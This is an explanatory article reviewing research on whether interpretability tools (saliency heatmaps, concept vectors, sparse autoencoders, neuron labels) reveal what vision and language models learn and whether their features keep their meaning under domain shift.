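Researchers call this kind of success the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintended cues from its handler (*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*). *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known case in machine learning, in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in a classifier's pictures of horses.

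That classifier had learned from labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in models that learn without task labels. In the preprint, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they began with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images and captions. To imitate the early pandemic, when COVID-19 scans were scarce, they combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a more varied collection on GitHub. All 342 COVID-positive images came from the GitHub collection.

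A linear head on PubMedCLIP's embeddings reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases. It made no errors on the NIH images, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it wrongly identified 40% of the negative GitHub images as COVID-19. The 40% comes from only 25 test images, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

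Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of COVID-positive X-rays and found that the similarity came largely from text printed on both images. They didn't need to know which collection an image came from to do this. They then used ordinary LRP to explain the head's decisions, and found that marks in the upper right corner of the NIH images counted as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub images had different marks, which would explain the false alarms. But the researchers didn't erase the text and test again, so other differences between the collections may have contributed.

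In its announcement *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, traces PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to CLIP itself. If this is correct, other models built on CLIP may share the problem.

### Logos, fishermen and better image resizing

The evidence about CLIP is stronger because Kauffmann and colleagues intervened. They fitted heads to distinguish eight kinds of truck in ImageNet. Using BiLRP, they found that two garbage trucks looked similar to CLIP partly because both photographs had a text logo in the corner. Earlier work had found that supervised classifiers used this logo, so the feature was not a complete surprise.

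The researchers added a similar logo to every test image, so that it no longer indicated a garbage truck. They also removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text:

| Encoder | Original images | Logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP, 1 feature map removed | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, 5 feature maps removed | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| CLIP, 10 feature maps removed | 85.0% | 85.0% |
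| CLIP, 20 feature maps removed | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% |

SimCLR and Barlow Twins are encoders that learn by matching altered copies of the same image, and the logos barely affected them. "Garbage truck" made up 55.1% of CLIP's errors on images with logos, compared with less than 15% for the other models. Removing five or ten feature maps almost eliminated the effect, which is good evidence that CLIP's sensitivity to text caused it. Removing 20 lowered performance by about four points even on the original images. A developer would need test images with misplaced logos to choose how many maps to remove, and removing them would presumably make CLIP worse at tasks that require reading.

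The fish results are less clear. For 16 kinds of fish, BiLRP showed that all three encoders responded mainly to the people holding the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then tested the encoders only on images with people, weighting the images to even out the classes. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins, from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 86.5% to 83.8% for CLIP. But it also fell on images without people, to 78.4% for SimCLR and from 86.2% to 81.9% for the supervised network, so the mix of classes may explain part of the drop. The pattern of errors is more convincing. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified images with people, they guessed one of the six fish that most often appear with people more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

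Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and text and faces help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to recognize that two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the picture is often enough to do so. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background became influential because it correlated with the labels. An encoder trained without labels can rely on a feature before anyone has chosen a task for which that feature could be spurious.

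Their last case concerns factory inspection. A simple detector compares a photograph of a product with photographs of good ones, pixel by pixel, and flags it as defective if even the closest matches differ greatly from it. On five kinds of product, the detector achieved an average F1 of 0.92, where F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that were correct. To explain the detector's output, the researchers extended LRP to divide it among spatial frequencies as well as pixels. Much of the contribution from irrelevant background came from high frequencies, which capture fine detail such as wood grain and noise.

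This suggested that the detector would do worse on smoother images. When the researchers switched to a better resizing method, which removes some of the noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26% and F1 fell to 0.80. Anomaly scores fell for every image, so resetting the detector's threshold might have recovered some of the missed defects. Retraining with blurred images restored F1 to 0.93.

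This detector has no learned encoder, but PatchCore, which uses features from a pretrained network, also fell from 0.92 to 0.85. With blurring, it scored 0.96. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues had earlier looked for such cases in other detectors in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), by subtracting the accuracy of a detector's heatmaps from its detection accuracy. A detector built on VGG-16 found defects in toothbrushes with an AUROC of 96.4%, but its heatmap accuracy was 76 points lower, so the heatmaps mostly highlighted the wrong places.

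### Maps that barely depend on the model

An edge detector can outline a bird without using the model, so a heatmap that outlines the bird may look convincing without showing what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and recomputed the maps at each stage.

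Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly did. Gradient × input fell in between. Its maps still looked like the bird after several stages, although their signed correlation with the original map had dropped to zero almost immediately. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, and some methods still produced maps that would look plausible to an analyst.

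Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LRP, but they cite a proof that one version of it is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks without bias terms. With γ = 0, BiLRP also reduces to a method built from gradient × input. These results are a reason to worry about both LRP and BiLRP, but they don't show how BiLRP would perform with a positive γ.

Later work questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that neurons with large activations in the lower layers tend to keep a strong influence after the layers above are randomized, so a good map should change only partly. It also shows that uninformative maps can get high scores. The test can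 reveal a method that ignores the model, but it isn't a sound way to rank other methods.

Heatmaps can also be fragile. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues that manipulated heatmaps, including through small changes to the input. This fragility matters under domain shift even without an attacker, because a heatmap can look different at a new hospital while the model uses the same features.

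### Can a heatmap reveal a feature that nobody suspects?

In the COVID-19 example, the researchers recognized printed text as irrelevant once they saw it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how well explanations work for people who don't know what to look for in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) to one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

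The maps highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model didn't. For hand X-rays, the researchers compared each map with an ideal map showing only the tag. Average similarity (1 means identical) was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal models. For dogs, it was 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal models, so a highlighted tag was little evidence of whether the model used it. None of the attribution methods reliably showed when a model relied on blur.

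They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The table gives the median rating for classifiers that relied on a spurious signal, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
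| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which tests concepts the user names | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty models.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information than people can see. For each artificial signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to use heatmaps to tell the two kinds of model apart, and tested it on heatmaps from models it hadn't seen. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second set, it succeeded even when the images didn't contain the signal. But training such a classifier requires building models with the flaw it is meant to detect, which isn't possible if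 nobody suspects that flaw.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. Networks from the first condition learned to use the watermark, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal. The researchers then made heatmaps with five methods, including LRP with the same settings as in the original watermark study.

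All five methods highlighted the watermark under all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which suggests that the famous watermark might have been highlighted even if the horse classifier had ignored it.

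This result has two caveats. Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, and in the 2018 tests the signs were what changed when the weights did. Networks that had never seen a watermark also did slightly worse on images with one, so some of the importance attributed to the watermark may have been real. Neither caveat justifies the usual practice of looking for bright regions and assuming that the model learned to rely on them.

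### Tests that compare many maps

Some newer methods look for patterns over a whole dataset. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which clusters the heatmaps of many images to find the model's recurring strategies. This helps when a shortcut is rare. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that shortcuts often change position between images, which makes them harder to find by clustering. Its method summarizes heatmaps by meaningful segments of the image rather than by position.

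Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare attribution maps from different models. To check whether a chest X-ray classifier uses signs of a patient's sex, for example, they train a second classifier on data in which sex and disease are unrelated, and a third to predict sex. They divide the images into regions and rank the regions by average importance for each model. They then test whether the first classifier's ranking agrees with the sex predictor's more than expected from the second classifier's ranking.

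This method addresses part of the problem that Clark and colleagues found, because a conspicuous region should rank highly for all three models. It also works for cues that people can't see. However, the auditor has to name the attribute and have labels for it, so the method can only test for attributes the auditor already suspects. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) instead trace predictions to regions of particular training images, and report that this revealed shortcuts, such as added patches, that ordinary attribution missed.

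### Tidier heatmaps as proof of robustness

To show that a repaired model no longer uses the background, papers on robustness often compare a heatmap from before the repair, which highlights the background, with one from after, which highlights the object. This is weak evidence, because a heatmap can highlight features the model doesn't use and miss features it does use.

Attribution maps are even weaker evidence if the training method optimized them. Medina and colleagues train a classifier of dog breeds alongside a classifier of backgrounds, and penalize overlap between the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps. The paper shows maps that centre on the dog and credits this focus for the method's better results. But the penalty directly rewards such maps, and the network could satisfy it while still using the background. Each position in the last convolutional layer draws on a wide area of the image,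 so the features at a bright spot on the dog may carry information about the grass around it.

Their accuracy figures are better evidence. On a hard test with new combinations of breed and background, worst-group accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 55.4% for the best rival, although results varied by almost 9 points between runs. The model still got about a third of its worst group wrong, which readers couldn't have guessed from the maps. Likewise, in the truck experiment, BiLRP identified the logo as something to test, but the evidence that the repair worked was that accuracy stayed at 85% when every truck had a logo.

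## Can an embedding be split into named features that keep their meaning in a new domain?

Researchers can split an embedding into separate features and give many of them sensible names. To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at inputs that activate it and describes what they have in common. But if those inputs all come from one domain, the name may be wrong in another. Attribution maps don't remove the need for names, because a bright spot on a dog doesn't show whether the model detected the animal's shape, its fur or something else in the same place.

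### Concepts that people name in advance

TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts with a name and looks for a direction to match it. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras, a researcher would:

1. Collect pictures that show stripes and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and save the embeddings at one layer.
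3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Its weights form the concept vector v for "striped".
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate ∇s · v, where ∇s is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the embedding. A positive result means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the score.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs with a positive result, and repeat everything with other random pictures to rule out chance.

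The first three steps amount to a linear probe. The fourth tests whether the model uses the concept, at least for small changes. None of the four steps tests whether v represents the same concept in another domain.

Suppose a researcher builds a concept vector for "cow" from the farm and desert photographs in the cow-and-camel example. The weights are again 2.20 for the object feature and 2.94 for the background, so more than half of the total weight is on the background. In the zoo, a cow on sand scores 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 along this vector, while a camel on grass scores +0.74. A vector built from zoo photographs would also be named "cow" but would have zero weight on the background.

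Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, build the names into the model. The network first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as a bird's wing colour and bill shape. A head then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the model gets a concept wrong, a user can correct it and see how the species prediction changes.

Developers name a concept unit after the labels they train it on, but the unit may learn something else that predicts those labels. If every visible hump in the source photographs belongs to a camel on sand, a unit for "hump" can respond to sand and never make a mistake on those photographs. In zoo photographs, it would then respond to a cow standing on sand. A developer who has concept labels for the zoo photographs can at least trace the failure to that one unit, which is harder with an ordinary network. Units that pass on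 probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can also carry information unrelated to their names.

Both methods require someone to list the concepts first, which is hard when nobody knows which signals to suspect.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features from unlabelled embeddings, and people name them afterwards. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic equations for an embedding x:

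z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z holds one activation per feature. It is much longer than x (8 to 32 times as long in their experiments), but most of its entries are zero for any one input. Each feature has two parts. A row of W_enc acts as its detector and determines how strongly it activates. A column of W_dec is its direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its activation. Together the directions make up the dictionary. Training minimizes

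L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes the sum of the activations. A variant called TopK drops the second term and simply keeps the k largest activations, setting the rest to zero.

The penalty on activations makes the dictionary depend on which properties occur together in the training data. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and the embedding represents cow shape and grass along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. If all dictionary directions have length 1, separate features for the cow and the grass have a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same embedding with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so training favours one "cow on grass" feature.

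A new photograph from the zoo shows a cow on sand. This feature best approximates the photograph's embedding at an activation of 0.71, which reconstructs half of the cow and adds half a unit of grass that isn't there. Someone who had seen only the training photographs might well have labelled the feature "cow".

### Labels from the strongest examples

Feature labelling is now mostly automatic. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) collect the 25 training images that activate a feature most and ask GPT-5.5 to describe what they share. Researchers who study language models do the same with passages of text.

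In the training domain, the features often match recognizable concepts. Olson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, and compared the features with WordNet, a hierarchy that groups ImageNet's classes into larger categories. They found 479 features that responded to nearly every class in a category and to no classes outside it, including features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. With the same test, they found six such features among an equal number of random directions and none among DINOv2's original coordinates. These comparisons are a good control, though 479 is only about 0.1% of the features they tested.

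Automatic labels can also be wrong without any change of domain. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, labelled "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations", helped identify headlines from the Obama years with an AUROC of 0.782. That label may be accurate, in which case the feature happened to correlate with the date.

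Their most instructive case is a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most to the English version and not at all to the French one. "The English phrase 'living room'" would have been a better label, but it's impossible to tell which label is right from English examples alone.

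Karmacharya and colleagues checked labels on a larger scale by asking GPT-5.5 whether the labels of the most active features fitted 200 ordinary ImageNet images, 200 images of unfamiliar things and 200 images with a changed appearance, such as artistic renditions. The labels fitted the unfamiliar and changed images less well than the ordinary ones, and the difference was greater in the later layers of the network. Their TopK autoencoders may be part of the reason. In the later layers, these kept 384 of 2,048 named features active for every image, even one unlike anything in the training set.

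### Can we name neurons instead?

A sparse autoencoder's features depend on the source data both when training finds them and when someone labels them. A model's own neurons (the hidden units inside its layers) don't depend on a separate dictionary. Researchers largely gave up on naming neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several studies from 2026 suggest that they gave up too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a feature set as sparse autoencoder features. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite earlier work by Chaudhary and Geiger in which neurons separated geographic facts better than sparse autoencoder features did.

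Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, based on a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were still unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on definitions, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. This choice may hardly matter for a single model and corpus, but it matters a great deal when a neuron's label has to hold in a new language. The figure also depends on whether weak activations count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so in a collection of shipping news the label "Titanic" could be misleading most of the time.

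*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested neuron descriptions by using them to make predictions. Given a description, a language model could tell text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. These results are strong, although random text is easier to rule out than text on a related subject.

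They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that someone could explain a prediction from a small share of the neurons. In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that this figure came from one model and ran a similar test on 23. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the increase in loss within 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token (a word or piece of a word).

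A neuron may also need two names, one for what activates it and one for what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely after a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, but the neuron's function is obvious from its effect on the output.

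In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also report that fine-tuning a model reuses functions its neurons had already acquired, so the neurons' names may still apply after the model is adapted.

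Still, using neurons removes only one of the two ways the source data matter. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. A fair test of transfer would be to write a neuron's description from one kind of text and use it to predict when the neuron fires on another.

### When the dictionary no longer fits

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of what goes wrong with dictionaries in a new domain. It covers sparse autoencoders and transcoders in language models. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs a layer's output from the layer's input, so it describes what the layer computes.

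Let h be the vector that the dictionary has to reconstruct. For each domain, Lim and colleagues calculate the matrix M = E[hhᵀ], the average of h times its own transpose, and take its r leading eigenvectors. These are the r directions along which h is largest, and they span what the researchers call the active subspace. They find the main r directions of the dictionary in a similar way. If Π_T and Π_D are the matrices that project onto the target's active subspace and the dictionary's subspace, the faithfulness gap is

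Δ = ‖Π_T − Π_D‖,

the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. It is zero when the two subspaces coincide and grows with the angles between them.

The first of their two bounds limits how large the gap can be. For a dictionary that matches the source's active subspace,

Δ ≤ (2/γ_S) ‖M_T − M_S‖,

where γ_S is the difference between the r-th and the next eigenvalue in the source. A small change in M can therefore open only a small gap, as long as the source has a clear division between major and minor directions. A large change in M needn't open a gap at all. If every h doubled in length, M would quadruple and the subspace would stay where it was.

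The second bound concerns the extra error E from projecting target vectors onto the dictionary's subspace instead of the best subspace of the same size:

(γ_T/2) Δ² ≤ E ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ².

Here γ_T is the same eigenvalue difference for the target, and λ₁ and λ_d are the target's largest and smallest eigenvalues. Suppose h has two coordinates and r = 1. On the target, the mean square of h is 10 along its main direction and 1 across it, and the dictionary's direction is 30 degrees from the main one. Then Δ² = 2 sin² 30° = 0.5. The best direction loses 1 unit of mean square and the dictionary's direction loses 3.25, so E is the difference, 2.25. With only two eigenvalues, both bounds equal (9/2) × 0.5 = 2.25. In higher dimensions the bounds generally differ.

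Lim and colleagues describe the active subspace as the directions the model uses, but their definition only measures the directions in which h is large. A dictionary with a small gap can therefore miss a low-variance feature that matters, just as PCA can.

### Rotating and refitting a dictionary

To repair a dictionary, Lim and colleagues need only about 2,048 unlabelled vectors from the target domain. Their method has four steps:

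1. Estimate the target's active subspace.
2. Rotate the dictionary's main directions into that subspace, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least.
3. Keep every feature's activations as they were and refit the directions by least squares so that they reconstruct the target vectors. A penalty discourages directions that leave the subspace or stray far from the rotated dictionary.
4. Mix the refitted and rotated dictionaries, using held-out target vectors to choose the proportions.

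This takes half a second for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Training a new dictionary on the target domain takes about 39 minutes.

To measure faithfulness, they removed the 32 features that contributed most to a prediction and recorded how far the model's score for it fell. A larger drop means that the features account for more of the output. The drop is normalized, but it can exceed 1. These are the results for GPT-2 Small on two kinds of unfamiliar text, company filings and prompts designed to induce hallucinations:

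| Dictionary | Transcoder, filings | Transcoder, hallucination prompts | Autoencoder, filings | Autoencoder, hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.025 | 0.737 | 0.667 | 1.134 |
| Original, trained further on target | 1.117 | 0.579 | 0.687 | 1.155 |
| New, trained on target only | 1.034 | 0.528 | 0.797 | 1.276 |
| Original plus residual dictionary | 1.542 | 0.921 | 0.650 | 1.243 |
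| Rotated and refitted | 1.618 | 0.963 | 0.809 | 1.303 |

The residual dictionary method, SAEBoost, trains a second dictionary on what the original failed to reconstruct in the target domain. It did almost as well as the rotated dictionary for transcoders, but slightly worse than the unchanged original for the autoencoder on filings. Dictionaries trained specifically for the target domain were not reliably better than the original either. On the hallucination prompts, a new transcoder scored 0.528, well below the original's 0.737.

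The repair doesn't always score higher than training a new autoencoder. On recent web text, a new autoencoder for the larger model Pythia-1.4B scored 1.681, while the repair scored 1.677. The gain from the repair nearly disappeared on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, where the score on hallucination prompts rose from 0.7892 to 0.7936.

Ordinary PCA on the target vectors, which produces no sparse features to name, scored 0.910 on the hallucination prompts in GPT-2's transcoder setting. The original dictionary scored 0.737 and the repaired one 0.963, so much of the improvement in this score may come from covering the right subspace, whatever the individual features mean. However, PCA damaged the model's predictions more when its reconstruction replaced the real activations.

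But covering the right subspace isn't enough, as Lim and colleagues found when they tried each part of the repair separately in the same setting:

| Repair | Faithfulness gap | Score after removing top features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but made the explanation much less faithful, probably because the gap compares whole subspaces and ignores which direction belongs to which feature. If two features swapped directions, the gap would stay the same, but each feature's activation would add the other feature's direction. Refitting matches the directions to the activations again. The theorems are sound, but they bound the projection error, which was a poor guide to faithfulness in this experiment.

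### Does a repaired feature keep its label?

The repair changes each feature's direction but leaves its detector alone, so the feature responds to the same inputs as strongly as before. Lim and colleagues caution that unchanged activations don't guarantee that a feature's meaning or effects stay the same.

In one example, they took a prompt for which GPT-2 should predict "American" and looked at the transcoder's three most important features. They compared each feature's contribution to 20 nationality words with its contribution to 10 other words. With the original directions, the three features together favoured the other words by 0.55. The same features, with the same activations, favoured the nationality words by 1.39 when the repaired directions were used.

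A label for what activates a feature, such as "text about someone's nationality", would stay accurate after this repair, but a label for what the feature does, such as "makes nationality words more likely", would change from false to true. Since the model itself never changed, at most one of the two dictionaries can correctly describe what these features contribute. The repaired one is more plausible here, though three features on one prompt are not much evidence.

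The repair also cannot help a feature whose detector fails in the new domain. Rotating the living-room feature's direction will not make it respond to French. Training a new dictionary could solve that problem, but its features may not correspond to the old ones, so someone would have to label them from scratch. A residual dictionary keeps the original features and adds new ones, so only the new ones need labels. This is useful to anyone who has already labeled many features, but it also preserves the old dictionary's mistakes.

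### Do classifiers built on sparse features transfer better?

If sparse features capture real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the source data. It might then do better than a linear probe in a new domain.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on text. They fitted one logistic regression to the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes in the source data, and another to the whole embedding. They evaluated both on eight shifted datasets, including translated text, altered names and harder versions of standard grammar and logic tasks. The sparse classifiers, which used only the selected features, often did worse.

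The evidence favours the explanation that relevant features stop working in the new domain, as the living-room feature did. The researchers also considered whether some of the selected features were spurious. To test this, they asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight features per task by how relevant their labels were, then dropped the low-ranked ones. On two of the three tasks they examined, the best single feature beat all eight together, but only by 0.024 and 0.052 in AUROC, which is small compared with the loss from the shift.

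Sparse features did expose one spurious pattern. On a task of telling AI-written text from human text, a leading feature responded mostly to full stops. The researchers checked the data and found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. However, an ordinary probe could have revealed the same pattern. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation.

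Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract property, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched for individual features in Gemma 2 that predicted answerability on SQuAD, a collection of passages and questions. The best features were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%. They then tried both on other kinds of question:

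- On short passages with similar questions, a few of the features matched the probe.
- On equations, some of which contained an undefined variable, several features and the probe did well.
- On questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people, a few features did fairly well and the probe did badly.
- On yes-or-no questions, the features did badly.

Neither approach transferred reliably. The autoencoder did contain good features for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, but they were different from the features that looked best on SQuAD, and finding them required labelled examples from those domains. Combining several SQuAD features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature in the other domains.

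Olson and colleagues got better results with images. They trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet embeddings from three encoders, fitted linear classifiers to all the features, and tested them on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Each cell gives accuracy with the original embedding, then with sparse features:

| Encoder | New photographs | Sketches | Hard natural images | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
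| DINOv2 | 75.0% → 75.5% | 62.2% → 63.4% | 58.2% → 61.8% | 75.2% → 66.3% |
| CLIP | 70.2% → 72.5% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 57.5% → 55.8% |
| ResNet | 68.6% → 66.4% | 28.8% → 25.4% | 5.0% → 2.6% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

Sparse features helped in five of the twelve comparisons, mostly by a little, and the largest change in the table is DINOv2's loss of nearly nine points on artistic renditions. The paper's conclusion that sparse features improve generalization is therefore too strong. Olson and colleagues also say that more tuning might have raised the scores of the original embeddings. They suspect that ResNet did worse throughout because it was trained only on ImageNet, so its embedding had little general information for the autoencoder to find.

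These studies reach different conclusions partly because they use the features differently. Heindrich and colleagues relied on single features and Kantamneni and colleagues on small sets, and both chose them using source labels. A classifier built this way can fail if one feature doesn't activate on French text. Olson and colleagues trained the head on every feature with over a million labelled images, so it could spread its weight over many features and didn't need any one of them to match its name.

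The results also depend on the baseline used for comparison. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that sparse features beat probes at tasks such as detecting toxic text, and that classifiers trained on English lost a moderate amount of accuracy in other languages. But they summed the sparse features over all the tokens in a text, while their probe used only the last token. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse features pooled over all tokens beat last-token probes 19.6% of the time. When the ordinary probe could also use all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

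Google DeepMind's safety researchers also reported negative results in 2025. Lim and colleagues cite the DeepMind team's finding that sparse features did worse than ordinary embeddings on unfamiliar data. In the title of its report, the DeepMind team said it was giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Even if features don't keep their meaning in a new domain, an unusual pattern of activations could be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Karmacharya and colleagues used this idea to build a detector for image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers and stored the average feature activations for each class. For a new image, the classifier first predicts a class. The detector measures the cosine similarity between the image's feature activations and the average for that class at each layer, and flags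 the image if the mean similarity across layers is low.

On eight datasets of unfamiliar things, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.924 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven competing methods. With a ResNet-50, the scores were closer, at 0.896 and 0.893. The averages include some easy cases, such as handwritten digits. On photographs of new classes that resemble ImageNet's own, the AUROC with the transformer was 0.726, and a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 84% of the new ones.

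Looking at several layers helped in every case. Images with blur, noise or other corruptions were easy to detect in the early layers but hard to tell from ordinary images by the last one, while artistic renditions were easiest to detect there. A developer could use this pattern to identify the kind of shift without trusting any labels. A rival method that compares raw embeddings with their nearest neighbours gained even more from the extra layers, though its final scores were lower, so the benefit isn't specific to sparse features.

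Shuffling the features' names would leave the detector's AUROC unchanged because the detector doesn't use them, so its success doesn't show that the names are right. The detector also can't detect conditional shift when the new embeddings resemble those from the original domain, as they did in the interval example.

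## Does a language model have one direction for truth, or one for each domain?

A language model can have both. Some directions in its embeddings separate true from false statements in many domains, and others do so in only one. A probe trained on a single domain can pick up a mixture of the two, which helps explain why similar experiments have led researchers to opposite conclusions.

Truth applies to almost any statement, so it is a good test of whether a feature keeps its meaning across domains. A researcher can train a probe on sentences about cities and try it on arithmetic, novels or the model's own answers. A probe that worked in every domain could flag false answers that nobody has checked.

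### The case for each position

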